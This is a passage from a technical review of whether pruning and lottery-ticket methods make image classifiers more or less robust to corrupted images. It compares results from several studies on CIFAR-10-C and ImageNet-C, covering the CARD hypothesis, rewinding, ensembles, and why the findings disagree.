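| One round of magnitude pruning, then fine-tuning | the dense network's trained values | 6.9%, or 3.7% at the lower learning rate |

The networks in the table that train from random weights change about 8.5% to 9% of decisions. A wholly random mask, which ignores the ticket's sparsity in each layer, changes 10% and is also less accurate on clean images. The networks pruned in one round, which keep the dense network's trained weights, change fewer decisions, and fewer still when fine-tuning is gentle. Tickets at 50% sparsity changed 8.3%, so the rate hardly depends on sparsity. These results are what one would expect if most of the changes came from training from scratch. They also fit the control in Liebenwein and colleagues, where networks that kept their parent's trained weights resembled it more than an independent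 dense network did.

That explanation is incomplete, because fine-tuning a pruned ConvNeXt-Tiny on Imagenette changed 11.7% of decisions, more than the ticket's 9.7%. The table also shows that, at this sparsity, the ResNet-18 ticket was about as accurate (94.39%) as the same mask with new starting values (94.33%) and the layer-matched random mask (94.34%). So the CIFAR-10 result applies to sparse networks trained from scratch in general. In the pretrained networks, however, random masks do much worse than tickets. For ConvNeXt-Tiny on Imagenette, they reached 87.5% at best, against 97.9% for the ticket.

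The company with the confidence gate has to recheck the gate after any model replacement, sparse or dense, so the cause of the changed decisions doesn't matter much to it. The cause matters a great deal for judging whether sparsity reduces robustness, but the changed decisions provide almost no evidence about that.

The corruption losses are better evidence, though they are also subject to ordinary variation. Kim's two fifteen-corruption experiments each trained three dense ResNet-18s, and the dense averages were 71.75% and 72.42%, a difference of 0.67 points without any pruning. A ticket's loss of 1.15 points is not far above that. But the loss appeared in all three of Kim's ResNet-18 experiments at 80% sparsity (1.57, 1.15 and 0.92 points), and in the main experiment corruption accuracy fell steadily as sparsity rose, with a gain of 0.16 points at 50% and losses of 1.57 at 80%, 2.77 at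 90% and 4.19 at 95%. Chance is unlikely to produce that pattern. Clean accuracy fell by 0.16, 0.49 and 1.24 points at the last three sparsities, so a test that tolerates a 1.5-point gap would, on these averages, have passed all of these tickets.

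## The case that lottery-ticket pruning can improve robustness to corrupted images

Hooker and colleagues tested a single pruning method, and Liebenwein and colleagues retrained every network in the same way. Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that the losses in both papers came from unsuitable pruning methods, starting networks that were too small, or both. They call a network that avoids the loss a CARD (compact, accurate and robust deep neural network). Their CARD hypothesis applies to "sufficiently overparameterized" networks, which have many more weights than they need to fit their training data. They propose that some suitable compression scheme can turn such a network into a compact one that is at least comparable in accuracy and robustness to the same network trained without compression. Compression here means pruning and, optionally, reducing the surviving weights to two values.

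The hypothesis doesn't define "sufficiently" or "suitable," so no single failure can refute it, because the failure can always be attributed to too small a network or the wrong method. Its usefulness depends on whether experiments can identify beforehand which methods and network sizes work.

### Six pruning methods compared

The main experiment covers five networks of different sizes in the VGG and ResNet styles, five sparsities (50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%) and six pruning methods. Diffenderfer and colleagues ran each combination five times, producing 750 pruned networks, and trained five dense copies of each network for comparison. They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C.

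The traditional methods, fine-tuning and gradual pruning, reduced robustness, as in the earlier papers. Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding moderately improved both clean and corruption accuracy. The initialization-based methods, edge-popup and biprop, improved corruption accuracy the most, even where their clean accuracy was slightly below the dense network's.

The paper plots these results. Exact figures come from a second experiment with three runs per setting. The table gives them for a ResNet-18 trained without data augmentation. Each cell shows the change in clean accuracy, then the change in corruption accuracy, in percentage points relative to a dense network that scored 95.1% on clean images and 73.7% on corrupted ones.

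| Method | Family | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | traditional | −0.5 / −0.1 | −1.0 / −2.2 | −1.7 / −5.7 |
| Gradual pruning | traditional | −0.8 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.8 | −1.2 / −0.7 |
| Weight rewinding | rewinding | −0.2 / +0.7 | +0.1 / +0.6 | 0.0 / +0.6 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | rewinding | +0.5 / +2.0 | +0.5 / +2.4 | +0.6 / +1.9 |
| Edge-popup | initialization | −1.4 / +3.0 | −1.2 / +1.9 | −1.1 / −0.6 |
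| Biprop | initialization | −1.4 / +2.4 | −1.0 / +1.4 | −1.3 / +0.1 |

(The edge-popup and biprop rows are for "global" pruning, which can remove more from some layers than from others. The paper's summary table swaps the "global" and "layerwise" labels for these two methods, so the rows follow its more detailed tables.)

Fine-tuning gets much worse as sparsity rises, but gradual pruning loses less than a point throughout. Hooker and colleagues found a much larger loss with gradual pruning on ImageNet.

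Of the six methods, only weight rewinding produces a winning ticket in the usual sense, and its gain is small. For the same rewound networks, the averages in the paper's detailed tables differ from those in its summary table by up to 0.8 points, more than the 0.6 or 0.7 points gained. The safest reading for ResNet-18 is therefore that tickets were as robust as the dense network. The larger gains came from learning-rate rewinding, which never resets the weights, and from edge-popup and biprop, which never train them.

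These two kinds of gain also differ when we account for clean accuracy. With learning-rate rewinding at 80% sparsity, clean error fell from 4.9% to 4.4%, a cut of about a tenth, and corrupted error fell from 26.3% to 24.3%, a cut of about a twelfth. The network made fewer mistakes on both clean and corrupted images, so its effective robustness may not have changed. Edge-popup made more mistakes on clean images and fewer on corrupted ones, which is a gain in effective robustness on any sensible curve that predicts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy.

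Diffenderfer and colleagues used the standard ResNet-18 for the two rewinding methods and the PreAct ResNet-18 variant for everything else, including the dense network. They chose the variant because it was more accurate and more robust. The rewinding rows therefore do not compare a pruned network with its own dense version, and the mismatch probably puts the rewinding methods at a disadvantage.

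### Which corruptions improved

The paper's *Supplementary Material* reports accuracy for each type of corruption. Averaging those figures within the four groups of CIFAR-10-C gives these percentage-point changes for ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity.

| Corruption group | Dense accuracy | Weight rewinding | Learning-rate rewinding | Edge-popup | Biprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 53.2% | −0.8 | +1.8 | +13.6 | +11.5 |
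| Blur (4 types) | 72.9% | +1.3 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Weather (4 types) | 85.6% | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Digital (4 types) | 79.4% | +1.4 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +0.4 |

Learning-rate rewinding improved accuracy on every group of corruptions, most of all on blur. Edge-popup and biprop gained almost entirely on noise, and their accuracy on weather effects fell slightly. An average over fifteen corruptions hides these differences, and the methods would have ranked differently on a benchmark with fewer noise types. The benefit also shrinks as sparsity rises. Edge-popup's gain on noise fell from 13.6 points at 80% sparsity to 7.3 at 90% and 2.5 at 95%.

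Biprop always gives binary weights, and Diffenderfer and colleagues started edge-popup from random weights that differed only in sign, so the gain could have come from binary weights rather than from the search for a mask. To check, they also ran edge-popup on ordinary random weights. Those networks beat the dense network on corrupted images at some sparsities too, though the binary ones gained most, so binary weights don't fully explain the gain.

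### Does the starting network have to be large?

In the main experiment, the highly sparse networks found by edge-popup and biprop became more robust as the starting network grew within each style. The second experiment provides numbers to check this pattern, since it includes four networks with very different numbers of weights. The table shows the change in corruption accuracy at 95% sparsity, without data augmentation. Its last column gives the range across edge-popup and biprop, each with global and with layerwise pruning.

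| Network | Weights before pruning | Dense corruption accuracy | Weight rewinding | Learning-rate rewinding | Edge-popup and biprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.8 million | 71.2% | −0.1 | +0.9 | −2.2 to −0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 73.7% | +0.6 | +1.9 | −0.6 to +0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 74.4% | +0.9 | +1.3 | −3.5 to +2.2 |
| WideResNet-18-2 | 44.7 million | 74.6% | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.0 to +1.5 |

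The gain from weight rewinding rises with each increase in network size. The other methods show a less regular pattern, but every method helped the largest network, and edge-popup and biprop hurt the smallest. The cleanest comparison is between ResNet-18 and WideResNet-18-2, which has the same design with layers twice as wide. All the methods did better on the wide version.

This supports the size condition, but it has a simpler explanation. At the same sparsity, a larger network keeps more weights. A WideResNet-18-2 at 95% sparsity has 2.2 million weights left, the same as a ResNet-18 at 80%. With edge-popup and biprop, the average change across the four variants is +1.3 points for the WideResNet-18-2 and +1.7 for the ResNet-18. For these methods, the number of remaining weights seems to be what matters, and the size of the starting network may matter only because it determines that number.

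In support of their hypothesis, Diffenderfer and colleagues also point out that pruning harmed smaller networks more in the experiments by Liebenwein and colleagues. The agreement is only rough, because VGG16 is large for CIFAR-10 and its prune potential was still much lower on corrupted images than on clean ones.

### What repeated pruning adds

Fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding both continue from trained weights, yet on the ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity their corruption accuracies differ by 7.6 points. To find the cause, Diffenderfer and colleagues started from fine-tuning and changed one thing at a time:

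| Procedure at 95% sparsity | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prune once, fine-tune for 40 epochs | 68.0% |
| Prune once, fine-tune for 148 epochs | 70.9% |
| Prune once, retrain for 148 epochs with learning-rate rewinding | 72.6% |
| Prune in 4, 8, 13 or 18 rounds with learning-rate rewinding | at least 75% |
| Dense network, for comparison | 73.7% |

Longer retraining and a higher learning rate both improve robustness, but a network pruned in a single round remains less robust than the dense network, and only repeated rounds make it more robust. The same held for weight rewinding. This matters when interpreting Kim's less favourable results, because Kim pruned in one round.

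Four rounds were enough to pass 75%. To leave about 5% of the weights, each round has to remove about 53% of those remaining, since $0.47^4\approx0.05$, whereas the usual 20% per round takes thirteen rounds. If $T$ is the length of the original training in epochs, $r$ the epoch to which each round rewinds and $n$ the number of rounds, training takes $(n+1)T-nr$ epochs in total. With $T=160$ and $r=12$, thirteen rounds take 2,084 epochs and four take 752.

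This leaves a gap in the evidence for learning-rate rewinding. The method repeats the full cycle of high and low learning rates, training the weights for thirteen times as many epochs as the dense network, and some of the gain could come from that extra training. A dense network trained through the same cycles would show whether it does, but these experiments do not include one. This is less of a concern for weight rewinding, which has the smaller gain, because each reset discards the later training and the final weights have had only 160 epochs.

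### Noise at one frequency at a time

The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C cover only some spatial frequencies. (A low-frequency pattern is a broad band of light and dark, and a high-frequency one is a fine stripe or checkerboard.) A network might do well on the benchmark because it handles those frequencies and no others. To test more of them, Diffenderfer and colleagues used an existing method called Fourier sensitivity analysis:

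1. Choose a pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies $(i,j)$ and build the striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains only those.
2. Add the pattern to every test image $X$, separately in each colour channel, to get $X+r\varepsilon U_{i,j}$. Here $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength.
3. Measure the network's error on the altered images.
4. Repeat for every pair of frequencies, and plot the errors as a heatmap with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

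They did this at three strengths ($\varepsilon=3$, 4 and 6). The main results are for Conv8, a small VGG-style network, at 80% sparsity.

| Family | Error compared with the dense Conv8 |
|---|---|
| Traditional | higher at more frequencies than for any other family, by 10 points in some cases |
| Rewinding | mildly to moderately lower over much of the spectrum, with learning-rate rewinding ahead of weight rewinding in a few regions |
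| Initialization | lower at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 points |

The 50-point figure overstates the effect of pruning. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the dense Conv8 for 100 epochs using Adam, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They trained the pruned versions for 160 to 250 epochs using stochastic gradient descent, with a falling learning rate and weight decay. Any of these differences could affect how a network responds to striped noise. The small Conv networks in the main experiment have the same mismatch in training.

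Comparisons between the families are safer. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning also used stochastic gradient descent, and they still did worse than the dense network at many frequencies. The ResNet-18 heatmaps are better evidence than the Conv8 ones, because the dense and rewound networks were trained with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of epochs per round. In the ResNet-18 heatmaps too, the rewinding and initialization methods withstood the patterns better than the dense network. At 90% sparsity, the benefit of repeated rounds and rewinding was clearest at low frequencies, near the centre of the heatmap.

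### Adding data augmentation

The usual way to make a classifier robust is to train it on altered copies of the images rather than prune it. Diffenderfer and colleagues tried two forms of this training. AugMix applies random chains of image operations, which exclude the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and blends the results with the original image. The other form adds Gaussian noise to half of the training images.

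AugMix raised the dense ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. Pruning an AugMix network to 95% sparsity with learning-rate rewinding added another 0.4 points. Pruning helped more on WideResNet-18-2, raising accuracy from 89.3% to 90.8%.

With AugMix, edge-popup and biprop scored below the dense network at every sparsity on both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-18-2, whether pruning was global or layerwise. Most of their earlier gain had been on noise, where the dense network was very weak without augmentation. AugMix fixed most of that weakness, raising the dense network's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 46.5% to 81.7%.

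These two methods still save memory. Diffenderfer and colleagues list a ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity with binary weights as 0.56 megabits, against 358 for the dense network. The smaller figure is one bit for each surviving weight and excludes the mask, which records which weights survive. Storing the mask uncompressed would add 11.2 megabits. Diffenderfer and colleagues also say that achieving the theoretical savings would need specialised hardware.

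### Ensembles that choose their members

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. It is usually more accurate than a single network but takes more memory. Using sparse networks reduces the memory needed, since six networks at 95% sparsity have 30% as many weights as one dense network. Diffenderfer and colleagues call an ensemble of sparse networks a CARD-Deck. They train half of the networks with AugMix and half with Gaussian noise.

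The simple version averages the predictions of all the members. The adaptive version first decides which half suits the images at hand:

1. For each image, compute how much of its variation lies at each spatial frequency. This is its power spectrum.
2. Take the reciprocal of each value, which gives more influence to the high frequencies, where the two kinds of augmented image differ most. Call the result $F$ and scale it to length 1.
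3. Average these profiles over a batch of 100 test images.
4. Compare the average with the profiles of 5,000 training images altered by AugMix and 5,000 altered by Gaussian noise, and find the nearest one in each set.
5. Use only the members trained with the augmentation that has the nearer match, and average their predictions.

The distance in step 4, for augmented training images $X_1,\dots,X_P$ and test images $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$, is

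$$d(X,Y)=\min_{1\le i\le P}\left\|\frac{F(X_i)}{\|F(X_i)\|}-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{F(Y_j)}{\|F(Y_j)\|}\right\|$$

The gate needs no labels or knowledge of the corruption. It sent all images with Gaussian or impulse noise to the noise-trained members, and all images with motion blur, snow or fog to the AugMix members. It also sent all JPEG-compressed images to the AugMix members, although the noise-trained members did better on them (90.7% against 88.8%, with learning-rate rewinding at 95% sparsity). The gate averages over a batch, which works when the whole batch has the same corruption, as on this benchmark. A mixture of foggy and noisy frames from a camera would be harder to sort.

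With two members, choosing which to run beat averaging them all by 1 to 2 points. With six WideResNets, the two methods scored almost the same (92.75% for choosing and 92.7% for averaging), but choosing halved the computation because only three members had to run.

The best ensemble used six WideResNet-18-2 networks, each 95% sparse after learning-rate rewinding. It set records for both benchmarks in 2021:

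| | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best earlier method | 94.93% | 92.17% |
| CIFAR-10, CARD-Deck | 96.8% | 92.75% |
| CIFAR-100, best earlier method | 78.90% | 65.14% |
| CIFAR-100, CARD-Deck | 80.6% | 71.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble took 53.6 megabytes. The earlier record-holder, a single ResNet-50, took 94.1 and used extra data and adversarial training.

Pruning accounts for only part of the record accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The dense WideResNet with AugMix scored 89.3%, one pruned network 90.8% and the ensemble 92.75%, so more than half of the improvement came from combining networks. The paper's tables don't include an ensemble of dense networks, which would need far more memory but would show whether sparse networks make better ensemble members than dense ones.

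The noise-trained members are also a problem because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen test corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had asked researchers not to train on. The effect is visible in the ResNet-18 results at 95% sparsity, where about three quarters of the net gain from using the six-member ensemble instead of one AugMix network came from the three noise types, and accuracy on contrast and fog fell.

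RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up to track progress in robustness, records these scores. In August 2025 its CIFAR-10-C table still listed the CARD ensemble first, with 92.78%. NoisyMix, a 2022 method, had the same score with a single WideResNet-28-4, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. The best single pruned network was fourth, with 90.94%.

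The CARD ensemble's leaderboard position is weaker evidence than it may seem, because its record dates from a period when its main competitors were networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The newest entries in the corruption table are from 2022, while the leaderboard's list of adversarially robust models includes work from 2024. Research on corruptions has moved to larger models and other tests. *LAION-C*, a 2025 benchmark, reports that large web-scraped training sets already contain most of the ImageNet-C corruptions, such as blur and JPEG compression, and that recent models' scores on older benchmarks have saturated.

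### What the theorem proves

Diffenderfer and colleagues offer a theorem in support of their hypothesis. Take a dense network $F$ with $\ell$ layers of width $w$, with bounded weights, that has the accuracy and robustness one wants. Then take a network with random binary weights, $2\ell$ layers and width

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ell w^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}+\ell w\log\frac{\ell w}{\delta}\right)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the random network contains a subnetwork $f$ whose output differs from that of $F$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every permitted input. This follows directly from Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's earlier theorem on binary tickets.

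This closeness preserves robustness. Suppose $F$ gives "cat" a score of 2.0 and "dog" a score of 1.5 on a foggy photograph, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The subnetwork must give "cat" at least 1.9 and "dog" at most 1.6, so it also answers "cat". In general, the two networks agree on any image, clean or corrupted, where the top score of $F$ exceeds its second-highest score by more than $2\varepsilon$.

For the same reason, the theorem cannot explain the extra 2 or 3 points in the experiments. Where $F$ confidently mistakes the cat for a dog, $f$ does too. The closer the approximation, the more exactly the subnetwork repeats the dense network's errors, so the theorem supports only *equal* robustness.

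The theorem also covers a different situation from the CARD hypothesis, which compares a compressed network with the same network trained whole. The theorem instead shows that the subnetwork exists inside a much larger network. For a modest $F$ with five layers of width 100, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the expression above gives a width of about 55,000, ignoring the constant that the $O$ omits. Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that existing proof techniques require the larger network, and they note that later work has improved the bounds. The theorem also gives no procedure for finding the subnetwork, so it doesn't explain why rewinding should succeed where fine-tuning fails.

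A second result, which concerns the ensembles, is a lower bound on robustness, defined as the average distance from a corrupted image to the nearest image that the network misclassifies. The bound falls as the distributions of augmented training images and corrupted test images move further apart. More training data of the same kind does not bring them closer, which is a reason to train members on different augmentations. Diffenderfer and colleagues also call an ensemble with a suitable gate "provably better" than a single classifier. However, their argument compares lower bounds, and a network with a better lower bound can still be less robust. In practice, a gate can also pick the worse members, as happened with the JPEG images. The result does not depend on sparsity, so it applies equally to dense ensembles.

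Diffenderfer and colleagues say they do not know why only some pruning strategies produce CARDs, or why compression can raise *effective* robustness, as edge-popup and biprop did for the Conv networks and VGG19 in the main experiment. Their ablation narrows the first question for the rewinding methods, since the gain appears only when rewinding is combined with several rounds of pruning, but it does not show what those rounds change in the network.

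## Why studies of corrupted inputs disagree

Liebenwein et al. and Diffenderfer et al. retrained their pruned networks in nearly the same way but came to opposite conclusions. Both used repeated rounds of learning-rate rewinding, with Liebenwein et al. rerunning the whole schedule and Diffenderfer et al. rerunning it from epoch 12 of 160. Liebenwein et al. found that ResNet-20 could lose 85% of its weights before it fell behind the dense network on clean images, but only 67% on corrupted ones. Diffenderfer et al. found that removing 80% of a ResNet-18's weights raised its accuracy on corrupted images by 2 points.

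Differences in network size and in how the studies measured a loss explain more of the disagreement. The retraining method can't explain it, and the extra epochs from repeated rounds can't either, because the ResNet-20 networks also had them.

### Small networks lose more

A dense ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. ResNeXt-29, the smallest network for which Diffenderfer and colleagues give exact figures, has 4.8 million, so it still has 240,000 after 95% of them are pruned. An unpruned ResNet-20 is about as small as the most heavily pruned network in that experiment.

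Kim's lottery tickets show the same dependence on size within one study. At 80% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the WRN-28-2 ticket (about 1.5 million weights before pruning) lost the most accuracy on corrupted images, the ResNet-18 ticket (11.2 million) lost less, and the ResNet-34 ticket (about 21 million) gained accuracy.

Network size only partly explains the disagreement. Liebenwein and colleagues put VGG16, which has about 15 million weights, and WRN-16-8, which has about 11 million, through the same pruning loop. On corrupted images, prune potential fell by 17 points for VGG16 and by 2 for WRN-16-8. Since the smaller network lost less, the arrangement of the weights probably matters as well.

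It is also unclear whether the number of weights before pruning matters, or only the number left afterwards. In the experiments of Diffenderfer and colleagues, only the number left seemed to matter for edge-popup and biprop, but the results for the rewinding methods suggest that the starting size may also matter. With weight rewinding, the WideResNet-18-2 at 95% sparsity gained 1.6 points, while the ResNet-18 with the same number of weights left gained 0.7. With learning-rate rewinding, the WideResNet-18-2 gained 2.5 points and the ResNet-18 gained 2.0. These differences are about as large as the discrepancies between the paper's tables, so the evidence is weak.

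### One bad corruption or an average over fifteen

Prune potential and average corruption accuracy can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 to 80% sparsity with weight rewinding. Its accuracy rose by 0.7 points on average over the fifteen corruptions but fell by 0.8 points on the three noise types. That loss is outside Liebenwein and colleagues' 0.5-point margin, so at that sparsity the network would fail their test on noise.

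Failures like this greatly lower a network's average prune potential over corruption types. If a network's prune potential were zero on the three noise types and equal to its clean value on the other twelve, its average would be 80% of the clean value. That would be 67.9% for ResNet-20, where Liebenwein and colleagues measured 66.7%, and 78.4% for VGG16, where they measured 80.9%. Noise alone could therefore account for nearly all of the drop in both networks. This fits their finding that ResNet-20's prune potential was close to zero on Gaussian noise but nearly normal on JPEG compression. WRN-16-8 can't have failed completely on any type, because a single zero would have lowered its average to 91.5%, and its average was 95.7%.

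Some disagreement remains even when both results are measured by excess error. ResNet-20's excess error rose by about 2 points under weight pruning. For the ResNet-18 with learning-rate rewinding, excess error fell by 1.5 points at 80% sparsity, because corrupted error fell by 2.0 points and clean error by 0.5.

Adjusting for clean accuracy can also change which method looks best. A line through Kim's full and small dense networks, with a slope of 1.77 points of corruption accuracy per point of clean accuracy, gives a rough reference for effective robustness. The table applies this line to eight sparse versions of ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity. Kim does not make this calculation, and two networks are too few to place the line with confidence.

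| Method | Clean difference | Corrupted difference | Rough effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, pruned in one round | −0.14 | −1.15 | −0.9 |
| Ticket's mask, new starting weights | −0.20 | −1.24 | −0.9 |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | −0.29 | −1.02 | −0.5 |
| SNIP (picks the mask before training) | −0.22 | −1.58 | −1.2 |
| Random mask | −0.84 | −1.84 | −0.4 |
| Random mask, matched layer by layer | −0.19 | −1.63 | −1.3 |
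| One round of pruning, then fine-tuning | −0.31 | −0.56 | 0.0 |
| Pruning in stages | −3.05 | −5.14 | +0.3 |

Pruning in stages lost by far the most corruption accuracy, but it has the highest effective robustness because it also lost a lot of clean accuracy. The tickets' corruption accuracy is slightly lower than expected from their clean accuracy.

### The pruning procedure matters most at high sparsity

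All eight methods in the table lost corruption accuracy, so changing the procedure did not produce a gain in Kim's setting. Repeated rounds of pruning barely helped, since iterative magnitude pruning lost 1.0 points and the one-round ticket lost 1.15. But in Diffenderfer and colleagues' ablation, which used 95% sparsity and learning-rate rewinding, going from one round to four or more added at least 2.4 points.

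Differences in sparsity probably contribute to the disagreement. In Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments, the four methods that train the weights changed ResNet-18's corruption accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.0 points at 80% sparsity, and by between −5.7 and +1.9 points at 95%. Almost all of the widening came from fine-tuning. A careless procedure does much more harm when few weights remain than when many do.

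The two studies differ even in their most similar experiments, which use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity. Diffenderfer and colleagues' weight rewinding gained 0.7 points, while Kim's iterative magnitude pruning lost 1.0. Part of this 1.7-point gap may come from the reset point, since Diffenderfer and colleagues reset the weights to their values at epoch 12, while Kim's standard tickets return to their original random values. Part may be ordinary variation between runs, which was more than half a point for Kim's dense networks.

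The rest could come from the training recipe (learning rate, schedule, number of epochs and so on). *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) attributes much of the earlier controversy over the lottery ticket hypothesis to the quality of the recipe. That paper does not concern corrupted images, but if the recipe can determine whether a ticket matches the dense network on clean data, it could easily change the ticket's accuracy on corrupted images by a point.

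### Mild sparsity rarely hurts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, tested tickets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for four things besides clean accuracy: distribution shift, uncertainty, interpretability and the shape of the loss around the trained weights. They conclude that a ticket of "appropriate sparsity", for example 20% to 99.08%, can match or beat the dense network on all four. Uncertainty and certain distribution shifts were more sensitive to pruning than the rest.

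The range of 20% to 99.08% sparsity is not very informative because it covers nearly every level anyone would try. With 20% of the remaining weights removed per round, it runs from one round of pruning to twenty-one. The point at which a ticket begins to fail depends on the network, the dataset and the measure. Chen and colleagues measured corruption robustness with Hendrycks and Dietterich's mean corruption error, and also measured how well a network's confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. A blog summary of their paper, *Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?*, reports that pruned networks did worse on corrupted images than on most other tests. It also reports that WRN-28-10 tolerated more sparsity than the much smaller ResNet-20, and that good results were harder to get on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

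Calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy, was harder to preserve at high sparsity than accuracy was. Random masks and masks picked before training gave better calibration than tickets did, but mediocre accuracy. According to the same summary, the paper's overall comparison of pruning methods used networks that kept 32.77% of their weights on CIFAR-10 (five rounds of pruning) and 51.20% on ImageNet (three rounds). The result that tickets can win on several measures at once is therefore best supported at these moderate sparsities.

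Results from a different family of methods, dynamic sparse training, are also favourable at low sparsity. These methods start with a sparse network and move its connections around during training:

1. Start with random weights on a random part of the network's connections.
2. Train for a fixed number of steps.
3. Remove the active weights with the smallest magnitudes.
4. Add new connections elsewhere, and return to step 2.

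Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of dynamic sparse training in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*. SET adds connections at random. RigL adds them where the gradient is largest, which requires computing gradients for the missing weights too. MEST keeps a small surplus of weights that shrinks to zero, and GraNet starts denser and adds back fewer connections than it removes. None of these networks is a lottery ticket, because the mask keeps changing and the method never trains a fixed mask and set of starting weights in isolation.

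Wu and colleagues propose that dynamic sparse training at low sparsity makes networks more robust to corruption than dense training does. In one test, SET at 50% sparsity beat a dense ResNet-34 on 18 of 19 corruption types on CIFAR-100-C. Their summary covers nine settings. The gains below are the smallest and largest among RigL, MEST and GraNet, each using gradients to choose which connections to add.

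| Test data | Network | Sparsity | Dense accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG16 | 40% | 73.32% | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65% | 0.13 to 0.91 |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42% | 0.40 to 1.08 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38% | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ten other synthetic corruptions | ResNet-50 | 10% | 40.38% | 0.12 to 1.06 |
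| ImageNet, corruptions that follow 3D scene geometry | ResNet-50 | 10% | 43.62% | 0.25 to 0.84 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base (a transformer) | 10% | 54.68% | 0.05 to 0.47 |
| UCF101, corrupted video | 3D ResNet-50 | 10% | 51.14% | 1.57 to 2.43 |
| UCF101, corrupted video | I3D | 10% | 53.58% | 1.42 to 2.72 |

Sparse training won 26 of the 27 comparisons and tied the other. Most of the gains on images are under a point, so their consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gain. Wu and colleagues chose one sparsity to present for each dataset, and describe the CIFAR-10-C results as good at "certain" sparsities such as 40%. The summary does not list clean accuracy, so a small gain could come from a network that is slightly more accurate on clean and corrupted inputs alike.

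Some of their figures look larger because they are relative to the dense network's accuracy. On ImageNet-C, MEST improved accuracy by nearly 25% under the most severe impulse and Gaussian noise. By this measure, a rise from 8% to 10% would be a 25% improvement. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, the same networks gained 0.26 percentage points.

To explain the gains, Wu and colleagues removed either the fine detail (high frequencies) or the broad patterns (low frequencies) from test images. Without fine detail, the sparse networks were more accurate than the dense ones on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Without broad patterns, the two were about equally accurate. They infer that moving connections around acts as a regularizer, which makes a network less reliant on fine detail and so less vulnerable to noise. They also found the missing weights concentrated in particular input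 and output channels, as if training had largely disconnected the less useful features.

This explanation is plausible, but removing fine detail is itself a kind of blur, so the experiment shows robustness to one more corruption without showing its cause. If sparsity discouraged reliance on fine detail, Hooker and colleagues' pruned ResNet-50s should also have resisted noise, but noise hurt them most. Those networks were 90% sparse, while Wu and colleagues' ResNet-50s were 10% sparse, so the two results are compatible only if the benefit disappears somewhere between those levels.

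Kim's ResNet-18 tickets on CIFAR-10 also did well at 50% sparsity and worse from 80% on, but their advantage over random masks on corrupted images grew from 0.5 points at 50% sparsity to 2.5 at 95%. So a good mask reduces the loss of accuracy at high sparsity but doesn't prevent it.

### Harder datasets leave fewer weights to spare

In Diffenderfer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, gradual pruning to 90% sparsity lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.8 points. The same kind of pruning lowered the accuracy of Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50 by 14 points on noise and 5 on other corruptions. The ResNet-50 has more than twice as many weights, but it had to separate a thousand classes instead of ten. At 90% sparsity it also lost 4 points of clean accuracy, which suggests it had few weights to spare.

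A cleaner comparison would hold the network fixed and change the dataset. Kim nearly does this with a ResNet-18 ticket at 50% sparsity, which gained 0.16 points of corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost 1.40 on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 test used only noise, where pruned networks tend to do worst, so the choice of corruption could explain some of the gap.

The dataset and the size of the network may together form a single explanation, because whether a network is "sufficiently overparameterized", as Diffenderfer and colleagues put it, depends on the task as well as the weight count. A network with many weights to spare on CIFAR-10 may have few to spare on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues cite Timpl and co-authors (2022), who found that sparse networks with a fixed mask can be more robust than dense ones when they are also wider and deeper, which keeps their capacity the same.

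For transformers, the evidence covers only mild sparsity. Kim's ViT-Tiny ticket lost 0.69 points at 50% sparsity on Imagenette, and the DeiT networks in the table gained up to 0.47 at 10%. Neither experiment tested a highly sparse ticket on the full ImageNet.

### Some of the differences are chance

*When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization* (Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues, 2023) removes whole layers instead of single weights. The researchers pass training images through an untrained network, score each residual block (two convolutional layers with a shortcut around them), delete the lowest-scoring blocks and train the rest on clean CIFAR-10. They prefer the GraSP score, which, like SNIP, multiplies weights by their gradients but also accounts for sign. The result is a shallower dense network, and so a ticket only in a loose sense.

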